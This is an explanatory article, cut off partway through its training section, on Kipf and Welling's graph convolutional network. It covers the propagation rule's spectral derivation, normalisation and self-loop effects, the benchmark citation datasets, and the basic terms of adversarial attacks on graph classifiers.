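# Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network: its propagation rule, its two-layer classifier, and its role in research on attacks and defences

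## Labelling the nodes of a graph from a few examples

A graph convolutional network is a neural network that classifies the nodes of a graph by mixing each node's data with that of its neighbours. Several designs share the name, but "GCN" usually means the one Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It is a small model, with two layers in its standard form. Since 2018, researchers have regularly tested it when studying how an attacker can corrupt a graph to make a classifier fail.

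Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers, illustrates the task. Each paper is a node, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. A node's features record which words from a list of 1,433 occur in the paper. Every paper belongs to one of seven topics, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms or theory, but the classifier receives the topics of only 20 papers per topic, 140 in all, and has to predict the rest. This is hard to do from the words alone, because 140 examples are few for learning what 1,433 words indicate. The citations help because a paper that cites three papers on genetic algorithms, for example, is probably about genetic algorithms too.

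Three matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with A_ij = 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of citations, so A is symmetric. The degree matrix D is diagonal, and its entry D_ii is the number of edges at node i. For three papers a, b and c, with edges only between a and b and between b and c, the diagonal of D is 1, 2, 1. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature, so it is 2,708 by 1,433 for Cora.

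Training uses the whole graph, including the words and citations of the other 2,568 papers, but not their topics. This is called transductive learning. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) defines it as learning in which the test nodes, their features and their edges are used during training, but their labels are not. An inductive method must produce a classifier that also works on nodes absent during training, such as a paper published next month.

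### Homophily and the penalty on disagreement

Citations are informative here because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of connected nodes to share a class is called homophily, and it is usually measured as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*, report 0.81 for Cora. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) computes the fraction at each node and averages over nodes, which gives 0.8252. Both figures are far above chance, since edges placed at random among seven equal classes would score about 0.14. The comparison with chance matters because, as Lim and colleagues point out, a graph with 99% of its nodes in one class scores high however those nodes are connected, and a score of 0.5 means little when there are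 only two classes.

Before the GCN, a common way to exploit homophily was to add a penalty to the training loss whenever connected nodes received different outputs:

loss = L₀ + γ Σ_(i,j) A_ij ‖f(X_i) − f(X_j)‖²

Here L₀ is the error on the labelled nodes, f(X_i) is the classifier's output for node i, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. A_ij is zero for unconnected pairs, so only edges contribute. The method is called Laplacian regularisation because the penalty can be written as fᵀΔf, where Δ = D − A is the unnormalised graph Laplacian. If papers a, b and c receive the outputs 1, 1 and 0, the edge between a and b adds 0 to the penalty, the edge between b and c adds 1, and fᵀΔf = 1. Kipf and Welling set fᵀΔf equal to the sum above, but that sum is twice as large because it runs over all pairs (i, j) and so counts every edge once in each direction. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing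 on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) counts each edge once, which makes the equality exact. The error makes no practical difference, because γ can absorb the factor of two.

Methods of this family differ in what they penalise. Label propagation fixes the labelled nodes at their known labels and gives the others whatever values minimise the penalty, without using the features X. Manifold regularisation trains a classifier on the features and penalises its outputs, while semi-supervised embedding can apply the penalty to a network's hidden layers. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) compared them on Cora with 20 labels per class. A linear classifier using only the words classified 57.4% of test papers correctly. Manifold regularisation reached 59.5% and semi-supervised embedding 59.0%, while label propagation, which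 uses no words, reached 68.0%.

So the graph held a good deal of information, but the penalty passed little of it to the classifiers that used the papers' words. This is probably because f(X_i) depends only on the words of paper i. The edges influence the weights during training, but the classifier does not use a test paper's citations when labelling it.

Kipf and Welling objected for a different reason. The penalty assumes that connected nodes probably share a label, but an edge need not mean that two nodes are similar. Lim and colleagues collected graphs in which edges don't indicate similarity. In a patent citation network where each patent is labelled by the period in which it was granted, only 7.3% of edges join patents with the same label. In a social network of 41,554 people, 47% of edges join people of the same reported gender, which is about the share expected by chance. On the patent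 graph, penalising disagreement between connected nodes pushes a classifier towards wrong answers.

Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty and made the graph an input. The GCN computes f(X, A), multiplying the features by a fixed matrix built from A, and trains on L₀ alone. This fixes the practical weakness, since a test paper's neighbours now directly affect its prediction, but it only partly answers the stated objection. Lim and colleagues observe that many graph neural networks still rely on homophily implicitly, because averaging over neighbours gives connected nodes similar representations and therefore similar predictions. Trained weights leave the GCN more freedom than an explicit penalty would, but the three citation networks in Kipf and Welling's experiments are all strongly homophilous, so good results there are weak evidence about graphs whose edges connect dissimilar nodes.

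### Frequencies on a graph

Kipf and Welling derived their model from signal processing, where a filter acts on the frequencies of a signal. A signal on a graph is one number per node, for instance a single column of X. To give it frequencies they used the normalised Laplacian,

L = I − D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1 (for any node with at least one edge), and its entry for an edge between i and j is −1/√(d_i d_j), with d_i the degree of node i. An edge between two much-cited papers therefore counts for less than an edge between two obscure ones.

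The eigenvectors of L are the graph's elementary signals, and their eigenvalues act as frequencies. The reason lies in the penalty. For an eigenvector v of length 1, vᵀLv equals its eigenvalue, and vᵀLv adds up the squared differences across edges after dividing each node's value by the square root of its degree. A small eigenvalue thus belongs to a signal that changes little from node to neighbour. The three-paper graph has three eigenvalues:

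| Eigenvalue | Signal on a, b, c (before scaling to length 1) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, √2, 1 | constant once divided by √degree |
| 1 | 1, 0, −1 | changes sign from one end to the other |
| 2 | 1, −√2, 1 | changes sign across both edges |

For every graph, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. Shuman and colleagues note that a connected graph has 2 as an eigenvalue only if its nodes split into two groups with every edge running between the groups. The nodes here split this way, with b in one group and a and c in the other.

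Any signal is a weighted sum of these eigenvectors, and a filter rescales the weights. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and shrinks the high ones, which smooths the signal over the graph. Laplacian regularisation is such a filter. Given a noisy signal y, Shuman and colleagues find the f that minimises ‖f − y‖² plus γ times the Laplacian penalty. The solution divides the part of y at eigenvalue λ by 1 + γλ. With the normalised Laplacian and γ = 1, it divides the three parts in the example by 1, 2 and 3. A signal of 1 at a and 0 elsewhere then spreads along the edges and weakens with distance, becoming roughly 0.58, 0.24 and 0.08.

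*Graph Signal Processing* (2017) lists several limits to the analogy with sound. The frequencies of a graph can be very unevenly spaced, several eigenvectors can share one frequency, and a high-frequency eigenvector may be concentrated in one part of the graph, whereas a sine wave extends over the whole line.

### The datasets

Kipf and Welling's main tests used three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The classes of Citeseer are fields of computer science such as databases and information retrieval. Pubmed holds papers on diabetes, and *A Comprehensive Analytical Survey on Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Graph Representation Learning Methods* (2021) lists its classes as type 1, type 2 and experimental. The features in Cora and Citeseer record word occurrences. Those in Pubmed are TF-IDF scores for 500 words, according to *Joint embedding of structure and features via graph convolutional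 networks* (2019), and a score is high when a word is frequent in a given paper but rare in the collection. Lim and colleagues put the homophily of Citeseer at 0.74 and that of Pubmed at 0.80.

Research on attacks mostly uses other graphs, or other versions of these graphs. Two studies from the Technical University of Munich established this practice: *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), and Zügner and Günnemann's later study. Both keep only the largest connected component of each graph, which is the largest set of nodes in which a path joins every pair. The table takes the sizes of the full graphs from Yang and colleagues and from Kipf and Welling, and the sizes of the components from Zügner and Günnemann.

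| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| Cora-ML, largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Citeseer, largest component | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PolBlogs, largest component | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 |

Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, so accuracies on the two are not comparable. The familiar Cora graph, with 2,708 papers, is a small subset of the original Cora data. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2017), in *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs*, extracted two new networks from that original data, one of 19,793 papers and the other, Cora-ML, of 2,995 papers before the restriction to the largest component. Cora and Cora-ML are easy to confuse because both have seven classes and just under 3,000 papers, and Zügner and Günnemann's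 main results table labels its Cora-ML columns "Cora".

Lim and colleagues count 5,278 edges in Cora, while Yang and colleagues count 5,429, probably because pairs of papers that cite each other appear twice in the longer list. Bojchevski and Günnemann use a different version of Citeseer, with 4,230 papers and 2,701 features.

PolBlogs is a network of political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election. Its nodes have no features, so a GCN usually uses the identity matrix as X, which only distinguishes the nodes from one another. PolBlogs is also much denser than the other datasets. A blog has 27 edges on average, while a paper in the Citeseer component has fewer than four, so adding or deleting a single edge changes a paper's neighbourhood far more than a blog's.

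The choice of labelled nodes varies as well. Yang and colleagues randomly selected 20 labelled papers per class and 1,000 test papers, and Kipf and Welling reused that split with 500 further labelled papers for tuning. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) showed that relying on one split is risky. When they replaced it with another of the same size, the ranking of four graph neural networks changed on all three datasets. The attack studies use random splits with more labels. Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes, half for training and half for validation, and Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10%.

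How much the graph adds to the words depends on the dataset. Over 100 random splits with 20 training labels per class, Shchur and colleagues compared a neural network that uses only the features with label propagation, which uses only the edges and the known labels. On Cora, the network scored 58.2% and label propagation 74.4%, while on Pubmed they scored about the same, at 70.0% and 70.5%. On Citeseer, label propagation scored 67.8%, compared with 45.3% in the study by Yang and colleagues. The splits differ, but part of the gap is probably because Shchur and colleagues kept only the largest connected component. In the full Citeseer graph, many papers are in small fragments that contain no labelled papers, so labels cannot spread to them.

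Models that combine both sources beat models that use only one in these tests, but the advantage can vanish with other protocols. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected results from 885 papers and found that on Pubmed the best features-only network often matches or beats every graph method in a given paper. This does not contradict the result at 20 labels per class, because the comparison may mix different splits and a features-only network gains a lot from extra labels. It means, however, that an attack on Pubmed's edges may target information that a well-trained classifier does not need.

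### The vocabulary of attacks

An attacker who wants a GCN to mislabel nodes can change the edges, recorded in A, or the node features, recorded in X. Zügner and colleagues call these structure attacks and feature attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes the changes after training, when the model's weights are fixed, while in a poisoning attack the changes come before training, so the model learns its weights from the corrupted graph. Zügner and colleagues consider poisoning the realistic case for transductive learning, because the test nodes are part of the graph the model trains on. The attacker's budget is the maximum number of changes allowed, with each added or deleted edge counting as one. In their main comparison, Zügner and Günnemann set the budget at 5% of the edges, which allows 399 changes on Cora-ML. Their attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels,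 but not the type of classifier or its weights. Such an attacker trains a surrogate model, chooses the changes that damage it most, and hopes they will also harm the victim, the model on which the experimenter measures the effect.

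## How the propagation rule is derived and what it computes

A GCN layer takes a matrix H, with one row of numbers per node, and computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW), where Â = D̃^(-1/2)(A + I)D̃^(-1/2) and D̃ = D + I.

In the first layer, H is the feature matrix X. The weight matrix W recombines the columns of H in the same way at every node. The propagation matrix Â recombines the rows, which is the only way one node's data can reach another. Training adjusts W but not Â. The function σ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

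Adding I to A gives every node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, so that its own features are combined with those of its neighbours. The rest of the formula is harder to motivate. Kipf and Welling derived it from the frequencies of a graph through a series of simplifications, the last of which replaces one matrix with another.

### From a spectral filter to a fixed matrix

Let the columns of U be the eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian L. For a signal x, the product Uᵀx lists the weights of the eigenvectors, a diagonal matrix g_θ rescales them, and U puts the signal back together:

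g_θ ⋆ x = U g_θ Uᵀ x

The star stands for convolution, because convolving an ordinary signal also amounts to multiplying its frequency components. In the most general version, training sets every entry of g_θ freely, so a single filter on Cora has 2,708 parameters, about 19 times the number of labelled papers. Applying the filter is also slow, because the number of operations needed to multiply by U grows with the square of the number of nodes. Computing U may also be impractical for a large graph.

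Requiring the multiplier for each component to be a polynomial in its eigenvalue solves both problems. Because (UΛUᵀ)^k = UΛ^kUᵀ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, the filter becomes the same polynomial in L and can be applied without computing the eigenvectors. The filter also becomes local, because multiplying by L moves information only between neighbours. A polynomial of order K therefore reaches nodes at most K steps away, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of edges.

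David Hammond and colleagues proposed this approximation in 2011, and Michaël Defferrard and colleagues built a neural network on it in 2016. They wrote the polynomial as a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials, which begin with T₀(x) = 1 and T₁(x) = x and continue with T_k(x) = 2x T_(k−1)(x) − T_(k−2)(x). These polynomials suit the interval from −1 to 1, but the eigenvalues of L run from 0 to λmax, which is at most 2, so they first rescaled L to L̃ = (2/λmax)L − I. The filter is then the sum of θ′_k T_k(L̃)x for k from 0 to K. On a path of three nodes, K = 2 can represent any filter exactly, because L has three eigenvalues and a quadratic can pass through any three values. On Cora, a low-order polynomial can represent only filters that vary smoothly with the eigenvalues.

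Kipf and Welling set K = 1, which leaves only straight lines. They expected such a filter to overfit less to local neighbourhoods in graphs with very uneven degrees, and they planned to regain complexity by stacking layers. They then set λmax to 2, arguing that training would adapt the parameters to the change of scale. This gives L̃ = L − I = −D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2), and the filter becomes

θ′₀x − θ′₁D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2)x,

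with one parameter for the node itself and one for its neighbours. To save parameters and computation, they tied the two together by setting θ = θ′₀ = −θ′₁:

θ(I + D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2))x

Tying the two parameters together fixes the shape of the filter. With two parameters, the filter multiplies the component at eigenvalue λ by θ′₀ + θ′₁(λ − 1), and training can make this line rise or fall. If both parameters are 1, for example, the filter returns Lx, which picks out the places where a node differs from its neighbours. That could help on the patent network, where most edges join patents with different labels. With one parameter, the multiplier is θ(2 − λ). Its magnitude is always largest at λ = 0 and falls to zero at λ = 2, so the filter is low-pass and training controls only its scale and sign. Stacking layers no longer adds much variety either, since k such layers without the ReLU have the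 multiplier (2 − λ)^k, up to a constant.

The tied matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Kipf and Welling worried that applying it repeatedly in a deep network would make values or gradients explode or vanish, so they replaced it with Â and called this the renormalisation trick. The table lists the status of each step.

| Step | Filter applied to x | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | U g_θ Uᵀx | definition |
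| Chebyshev polynomials up to order K | Σ θ′_k T_k(L̃)x | approximation |
| K = 1 | θ′₀x + θ′₁L̃x | coarser approximation |
| λmax = 2 | θ′₀x − θ′₁D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2)x | approximation, exact if the largest eigenvalue is 2 |
| One parameter | θ(I + D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2))x | added constraint |
| Renormalisation trick | θÂx | substitution |

No algebra turns the fifth row into the sixth. The two matrices differ in their eigenvalues and in their eigenvectors.

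For a feature matrix X with C columns, each of the F outputs has one parameter per input column. Collecting these parameters in a C by F matrix W gives ÂXW, and applying the activation function σ gives the layer defined above.

### The renormalisation trick on three nodes

Take the path 1-2-3, which has the same shape as the graph of papers a, b and c. Its largest Laplacian eigenvalue is 2, so setting λmax to 2 is exact here. The tied matrix I + D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2) has the rows

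(1, 0.71, 0), (0.71, 1, 0.71), (0, 0.71, 1),

where 0.71 is 1/√2. With self-loops, the diagonal of D̃ is 2, 3, 2, and Â has the rows

(0.50, 0.41, 0), (0.41, 0.33, 0.41), (0, 0.41, 0.50),

where 0.41 is 1/√6. Repeated multiplication, without weights or ReLU, affects the three components as follows.

| Component | Tied matrix: one step | Ten steps | Â: one step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothest | 2 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
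| Opposite signs at the two ends | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| Sign change across both edges | 0 | 0 | −1/6 | about 0.00000002 |

A signal of 1 at node 1 and 0 elsewhere becomes roughly 256, 362, 256 after ten steps with the tied matrix, and 0.29, 0.35, 0.29 after ten steps with Â. The renormalization trick therefore prevents the growth that Kipf and Welling feared. It does not change the relative growth of the components, because the smoothest one increases by a factor of 1,024 relative to the second with either matrix.

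Stability is a weak explanation for the renormalisation trick in the standard GCN, because applying the tied matrix in both layers could enlarge a component of the signal at most fourfold. Halving the tied matrix would also have kept its eigenvalues at or below 1, and training could have scaled the weights by one half to the same effect. Yet in Kipf and Welling's two-layer tests, the model with the renormalised matrix was 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the model with the tied one.

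In *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) sought to explain the effect of self-loops in terms of graph frequencies. Â equals I minus the normalised Laplacian of the graph with self-loops, so it multiplies a component at eigenvalue μ of the Laplacian by 1 − μ. For eigenvalues between 0 and 1, this is a low-pass filter. Between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative and grows in size, so high frequencies, which Li and colleagues regard mostly as noise, pass through. On Cora, they found that self-loops shrink the range of eigenvalues from 0–2 to 0–1.5. This reduces the size of the multiplier at the top of the range from 1 to 0.5, or to 0.25 after two layers. On the three-node path, self-loops reduce the largest eigenvalue from 2 to 7/6.

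This explains why Â should outperform D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2), which has no self-term. It does not explain why Â outperforms the tied matrix, whose multiplier 2 − λ is already low-pass over the whole range. A more likely reason is how each matrix weights a node's own features. The halved tied matrix gives them a weight of 1/2 whatever the node's degree, whereas Â gives them 1/(d_i + 1), so neighbours contribute more to the result for a paper with many citations. Neither Kipf and Welling nor Li and colleagues describe an experiment that isolates this effect.

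Alfke and Stoll (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Classification on Non-Sparse Graphs Using Low-Rank Graph Convolutional Networks*, left the trick out because they got better results without it, although they give no figures for the comparison. They worked with graphs in which nearly every pair of nodes is connected, and with hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two nodes. The eigenvalues of their hypergraph Laplacian never exceed 1, so the filter 1 − λ is low-pass even without the trick, and the problem that Li and colleagues describe does not arise.

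### What each node receives

The same rule has a form without eigenvectors. Written for a single node i with features h_i, the layer computes

h_i′ = σ( [ h_i/(d_i + 1) + Σ_j h_j/√((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)) ] W ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of i. Each node adds its own features to those of its neighbours, using weights that depend only on degrees, and then applies the same trained matrix as every other node. Kipf and Welling contrast this with an earlier network by David Duvenaud and colleagues, which learned a separate weight matrix for each degree and so did not scale to graphs where degrees vary widely.

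Reading the rule as neighbourhood mixing makes it easier to follow the effect of a change to the graph. Each layer carries information one step, so a node's prediction in the standard two-layer GCN depends on the features of nodes up to two steps away. Adding a single edge also changes more than one entry of Â. For example, an edge between nodes 1 and 3 of the path turns the graph into a triangle, and every entry of Â becomes 1/3. Node 2 gains no neighbour, but the weight of each of its existing neighbours falls from 0.41 to 0.33 because their degrees have risen.

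Self-loops also let the propagation rule handle isolated nodes. Without self-loops, a node with no edges has degree 0, so computing D^(-1/2) would require dividing by zero. Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020), in *Let's Agree to Degree*, assume for this reason that their graphs have no isolated nodes. A self-loop raises the node's degree to d_i + 1 = 1, so its own features receive weight 1 and the layer acts on it like an ordinary neural network layer that ignores the graph. If an attacker deletes all of a paper's edges in a citation network, the GCN therefore classifies that paper from its words alone.

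Software can also avoid division by zero without adding self-loops. The code quoted in *Sym normalization of adj matrix*, a Deep Graph Library forum thread, sets any degree below 1 to 1 before taking the power −1/2. But unless the user adds a self-loop, an isolated node has no neighbours to sum over and receives zeros in place of its own features.

### Symmetric and row normalisation

A GCN layer only roughly averages over neighbours, although people often describe it as doing so. The weights in an average sum to one, but the rows of Â for the three-node path sum to 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91. The deviation is much larger when degrees are very uneven. If 99 nodes each connect only to a common hub, the hub's row sums to about 7.0 and every other row to 0.57. Even if all 100 nodes have identical features, one layer gives the hub values 12 times as large as those of the other nodes.

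A true average divides each row of A + I by its sum, which gives D̃^(-1)(A + I). For the path, the rows are

(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 1/2, 1/2).

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as Â, namely 1, 1/2 and −1/6, because D̃^(-1)(A + I) = D̃^(-1/2)ÂD̃^(1/2) and a similarity transformation leaves eigenvalues unchanged. The eigenvalues therefore give no reason to prefer either matrix. The eigenvectors differ, so repeated row-normalised steps bring all the nodes of a connected graph to one common value, while repeated steps with Â bring them to values proportional to √(d_i + 1). The online tutorial *Graph Convolutional Networks* prefers the symmetric form because its dynamics are "more interesting" than plain averaging, which is a weak reason. The spectral derivation does favour the symmetric form, since it starts from a symmetric Laplacian.

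Symmetric normalisation gives a hub less weight at each neighbour than row normalisation does, so a much-cited paper contributes less to each paper that cites it. In the graph with 99 nodes around a hub, row normalisation gives the hub's features a weight of 0.5 at each of the other nodes, equal to the weight of the node's own features. Under Â, the hub's features have a weight of 1/√200, or about 0.07.

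Donnat and Jeong (2023), in *Studying the Effect of GNN Spatial Convolutions On The Embedding Space's Geometry*, studied a family of matrices that includes both forms. They replace the power −1/2 with −α and the self-loop weight 1 with β, so the GCN has α = 0.5 and β = 1. They also consider a version of each matrix with every row divided by its sum. For the symmetric matrices, they derive an upper bound on how far a node's output can lie from the origin, with leading term (d_i + β)^(1−2α). This term grows with degree when α is below 0.5, so high-degree nodes can lie farther out, and shrinks with degree when α is above 0.5, which keeps them closer to the origin. Points far from the origin can have more influence on the linear classifier that forms a GCN's last step.

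The GCN, which has α = 0.5, is neutral to degree only where neighbours have similar degrees. The leading term of the bound does not depend on degree at this α, but further terms depend on how a node's degree differs from those of its neighbours, and the hub example shows how large their effect can be. Donnat and Jeong's own calculation for a random graph with two groups also shows an effect of degree. Each node in that graph has a popularity parameter that controls how many edges it gets, and the average output is proportional to the popularity raised to the power 1 − α. For the GCN this is the square root, so a node with four times the popularity has an output about twice as long.

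Whether this sensitivity to degree helps depends on the data. Donnat and Jeong built a graph of four dense clusters with sparse fringes and made the features noisier at either the high-degree or the low-degree nodes. Increasing α, which pulls high-degree nodes in, made the symmetric form more accurate when those nodes were noisier and less accurate when the low-degree nodes were. The row-normalised form's accuracy depended less on α in both cases.

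On real graphs, they compared Â with the same matrix after dividing each row by its sum. Â scored 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points higher on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which is less than the spread between runs. It scored 3.5 points lower on a network of products that customers buy together, and 13.6 points lower on Cornell, a network of 183 web pages in which only 31% of edges join pages of the same class. The standard benchmarks are therefore poor evidence for preferring the symmetric form in general.

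*Analysis of Convolutions, Non-linearity and Depth in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts with the square-root result. It studies a random graph using a kernel, a table of similarities between nodes that describes how a very wide network learns. Under row normalisation, the average similarity of two nodes depends on whether they share a class and not on their individual degree parameters.

Normalisation that stops output size from depending on degree does not make a classifier equally accurate at all degrees. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, showed that graph neural networks tend to misclassify low-degree nodes more often under either normalisation. Their argument uses the margin between the scores of the correct class and a given wrong one. If this margin has a positive mean m and variance v, the probability of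 an error is at most 1/(1 + m²/v). Having more neighbours provides more independent evidence, which lowers v. In their simplified one-layer model with row normalisation, the bound on v is proportional to 1 + 1/d, which is 2 for a node with one neighbour and 1.05 for a node with 20. The error bound also falls as m increases, and m is larger when the neighbours share the node's class or belong to the training set.

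The argument relies on an upper bound and assumes that features are independent once the classes are known, so it establishes a tendency to which individual nodes can be exceptions. Subramonian and colleagues' measurements agree with it. On Citeseer, high-degree nodes generally had a lower test loss under both normalisations. Under the symmetric form, training also reduced the loss more slowly on low-degree nodes than on high-degree ones. Small row sums are a plausible cause, because a node that receives small inputs also contributes little to the gradient. Subramonian and colleagues also found that self-loops widen the gap between high-degree and low-degree nodes in the diversity of the neighbours they draw on.

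### The GCN as a colouring algorithm

The spectral reading explains why a GCN smooths features, and neighbourhood mixing explains how much each edge contributes. Kipf and Welling offered a third reading, based on the Weisfeiler-Lehman algorithm of 1968, to address a question the other two leave open: which nodes a GCN can tell apart. The algorithm starts by giving every node a colour. In each round, it recolours each node according to the node's old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours, so two nodes get the same new colour only if they match in both respects. It stops when a round separates no further nodes. The GCN layer replaces the colours with vectors, and the recolouring step with a weighted sum, a trained matrix and a nonlinearity. Kipf and Welling therefore called the GCN, "loosely speaking", a differentiable generalisation of the algorithm with trainable parameters.

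The analogy suggests that a GCN should extract useful structure even before training, since the colouring algorithm needs no training either. Kipf and Welling tested this on a social network of the 34 members of a karate club, whom an earlier clustering method had divided into four communities. They used no features beyond the identity of each node. A three-layer GCN with random weights assigned each member a position in the plane, and they judged the result comparable to that of DeepWalk, which learns positions from random walks. After 300 training steps with one labelled member per community, straight lines could separate the four communities. The result with random weights rests on a visual comparison of one representative plot. It also does not favour the colouring interpretation over the others, because smoothing alone would place members of the same community close together.

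Geerts and colleagues made the comparison exact and found that the GCN can be either ahead of the algorithm or behind it in separating nodes. It can be one round ahead because its weights contain the neighbours' degrees, which the algorithm's colours reflect only after the first round. In their example, two connected nodes have the same colour and the same degree, and each has one further neighbour of a second colour. The algorithm's first round cannot separate the two nodes. But one of the further neighbours has degree 3 and the other degree 1, so the GCN weights them by 1/√12 and 1/√6, and a single layer gives the two nodes different outputs. The GCN is never more than one round ahead, because nodes that the algorithm cannot separate after t + 1 rounds also have equal outputs after t GCN layers, whatever the learned weights.

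A GCN can lose differences between nodes that the Weisfeiler-Lehman algorithm preserves. In a graph of two nodes joined by an edge, with colours (1, 0) and (0, 1), the algorithm keeps the nodes distinct. In the GCN, both rows of Â are (1/2, 1/2), so both nodes receive the mixture (1/2, 1/2), and no choice of weights or number of layers can separate them again. The same happens to any two connected nodes that share all their other neighbours, such as the members of a triangle with no outside edges. A GCN has to give all three members the same label, even if their words clearly belong to three topics.

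This merging is mostly useful on a strongly homophilous graph, since such nodes probably share a class. It is the purpose of the layer under the smoothing interpretation, but a loss of information under the colouring one.

### The weight of a node's own features

Kipf and Welling listed several assumptions built into the rule. One is that edges have no direction, because the derivation needs a symmetric A to obtain real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors. The rule also has no natural place for data attached to edges. They worked around both restrictions on NELL, a knowledge graph whose edges are directed relations between entities. For each relation r from entity e₁ to entity e₂, they created two new nodes, r₁ and r₂, and joined e₁ to r₁ and e₂ to r₂ by undirected edges. The new nodes represent the relation's direction and type, but they make the graph much larger.

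The rule also treats a node's connection to itself as equal in importance to an edge. Both count as 1 in A + I, but normalisation can make their weights unequal. At node 2 of the path, the node's own features have weight 0.33 and those of each neighbour 0.41, because the neighbours have lower degrees. Kipf and Welling suggested that some datasets might need a different balance and proposed replacing A + I with A + λI, where λ is a weight that training could learn, unrelated to the eigenvalues. If the degree matrix changes accordingly to D + λI, the results for the path are as follows.

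| λ | Own weight at node 2 | Weight of each neighbour | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1, 1/2, −1/6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1, 2/3, 1/6 |

A larger λ keeps more of each node's own features and removes the negative eigenvalue, but smooths less. As λ grows without limit, the matrix approaches I and the GCN becomes an ordinary neural network. Donnat and Jeong note that PyTorch Geometric uses λ = 2 in some default settings. In their tests on Cora, the choice of λ made little difference until it was large enough to far outweigh the neighbours. They attribute this to homophily, which makes a paper's features largely redundant with those of its neighbours.

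The proposal also fixes the failure on two connected nodes. With a self-loop weight of 1/2 and the usual division by degrees plus one, their rows become (1/4, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/4), and the outputs differ. Geerts and colleagues proved that, on any fixed graph, a GCN with a suitable self-loop weight between 0 and 1 and an added constant can reproduce every round of the colouring algorithm. They choose the weights separately for each graph, so the proof does not give a single network that works on all graphs.

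Adjusting the self-loop changes only how much weight a node gives its own features, while the normalisation determines how the remaining weight is divided among its neighbours. In *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation*, Lu (2026) makes the normalisation adjustable through two parameters, with row normalisation as the default. The resulting methods are designed for graphs in which connected nodes often differ in class, and they outperformed earlier methods on six of seven benchmark datasets.

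## The two-layer classifier and its tests on citation networks

The standard GCN applies the propagation rule twice and converts the result into class probabilities:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(ÂXW₀)W₁)

The product ÂXW₀ gives every node a few hidden values, each a weighted sum of the words in that node's paper and its neighbours. After the ReLU, W₁ turns the hidden values into one score per class, and the outer Â mixes the scores of neighbouring nodes. Softmax exponentiates each node's scores and divides the results by their sum, so row i of Z holds the class probabilities for node i. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

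For Cora, Kipf and Welling used 16 hidden values per node. W₀ therefore has 1,433 × 16 = 22,928 entries and W₁ has 16 × 7 = 112. The model has 23,040 weights, excluding biases, or about 165 for each of the 140 labels.

### A forward pass on three nodes

In this example, each node on the earlier path 1-2-3 has a single feature, with values x = (1, 0, 0), so only node 1's is nonzero. Each node has one hidden value, with W₀ = 1, and there are two classes, with W₁ = (1, −1). A positive hidden value therefore raises the score for class 1 and lowers the score for class 2 by the same amount.

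| Node | Feature | Hidden value after layer 1 | Scores after layer 2 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42, −0.42 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.34, −0.34 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.17, −0.17 | 0.58 |

After the first layer, node 3 still has the value 0, because neither it nor node 2 started with a feature. In the second layer it receives 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.17 from node 2, which raises its probability for class 1 to about 0.58. A one-layer GCN would have left the probability at 0.50, because the only feature in the graph is two steps away from node 3.

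Adding or deleting a single edge changes these probabilities even when the weights stay fixed. Deleting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 isolates node 3 and returns its probability to 0.50, while the probabilities of nodes 1 and 2 rise to 0.73. Adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 instead makes every entry of Â equal to 1/3 and gives all three nodes a probability of 0.66. This is higher than before for node 3 but lower for node 1, whose own feature now counts for less.

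### Training on the labelled nodes

The loss covers only the nodes whose labels the classifier receives:

L₀ = −Σ_(labelled i) Σ_c Y_ic ln Z_ic

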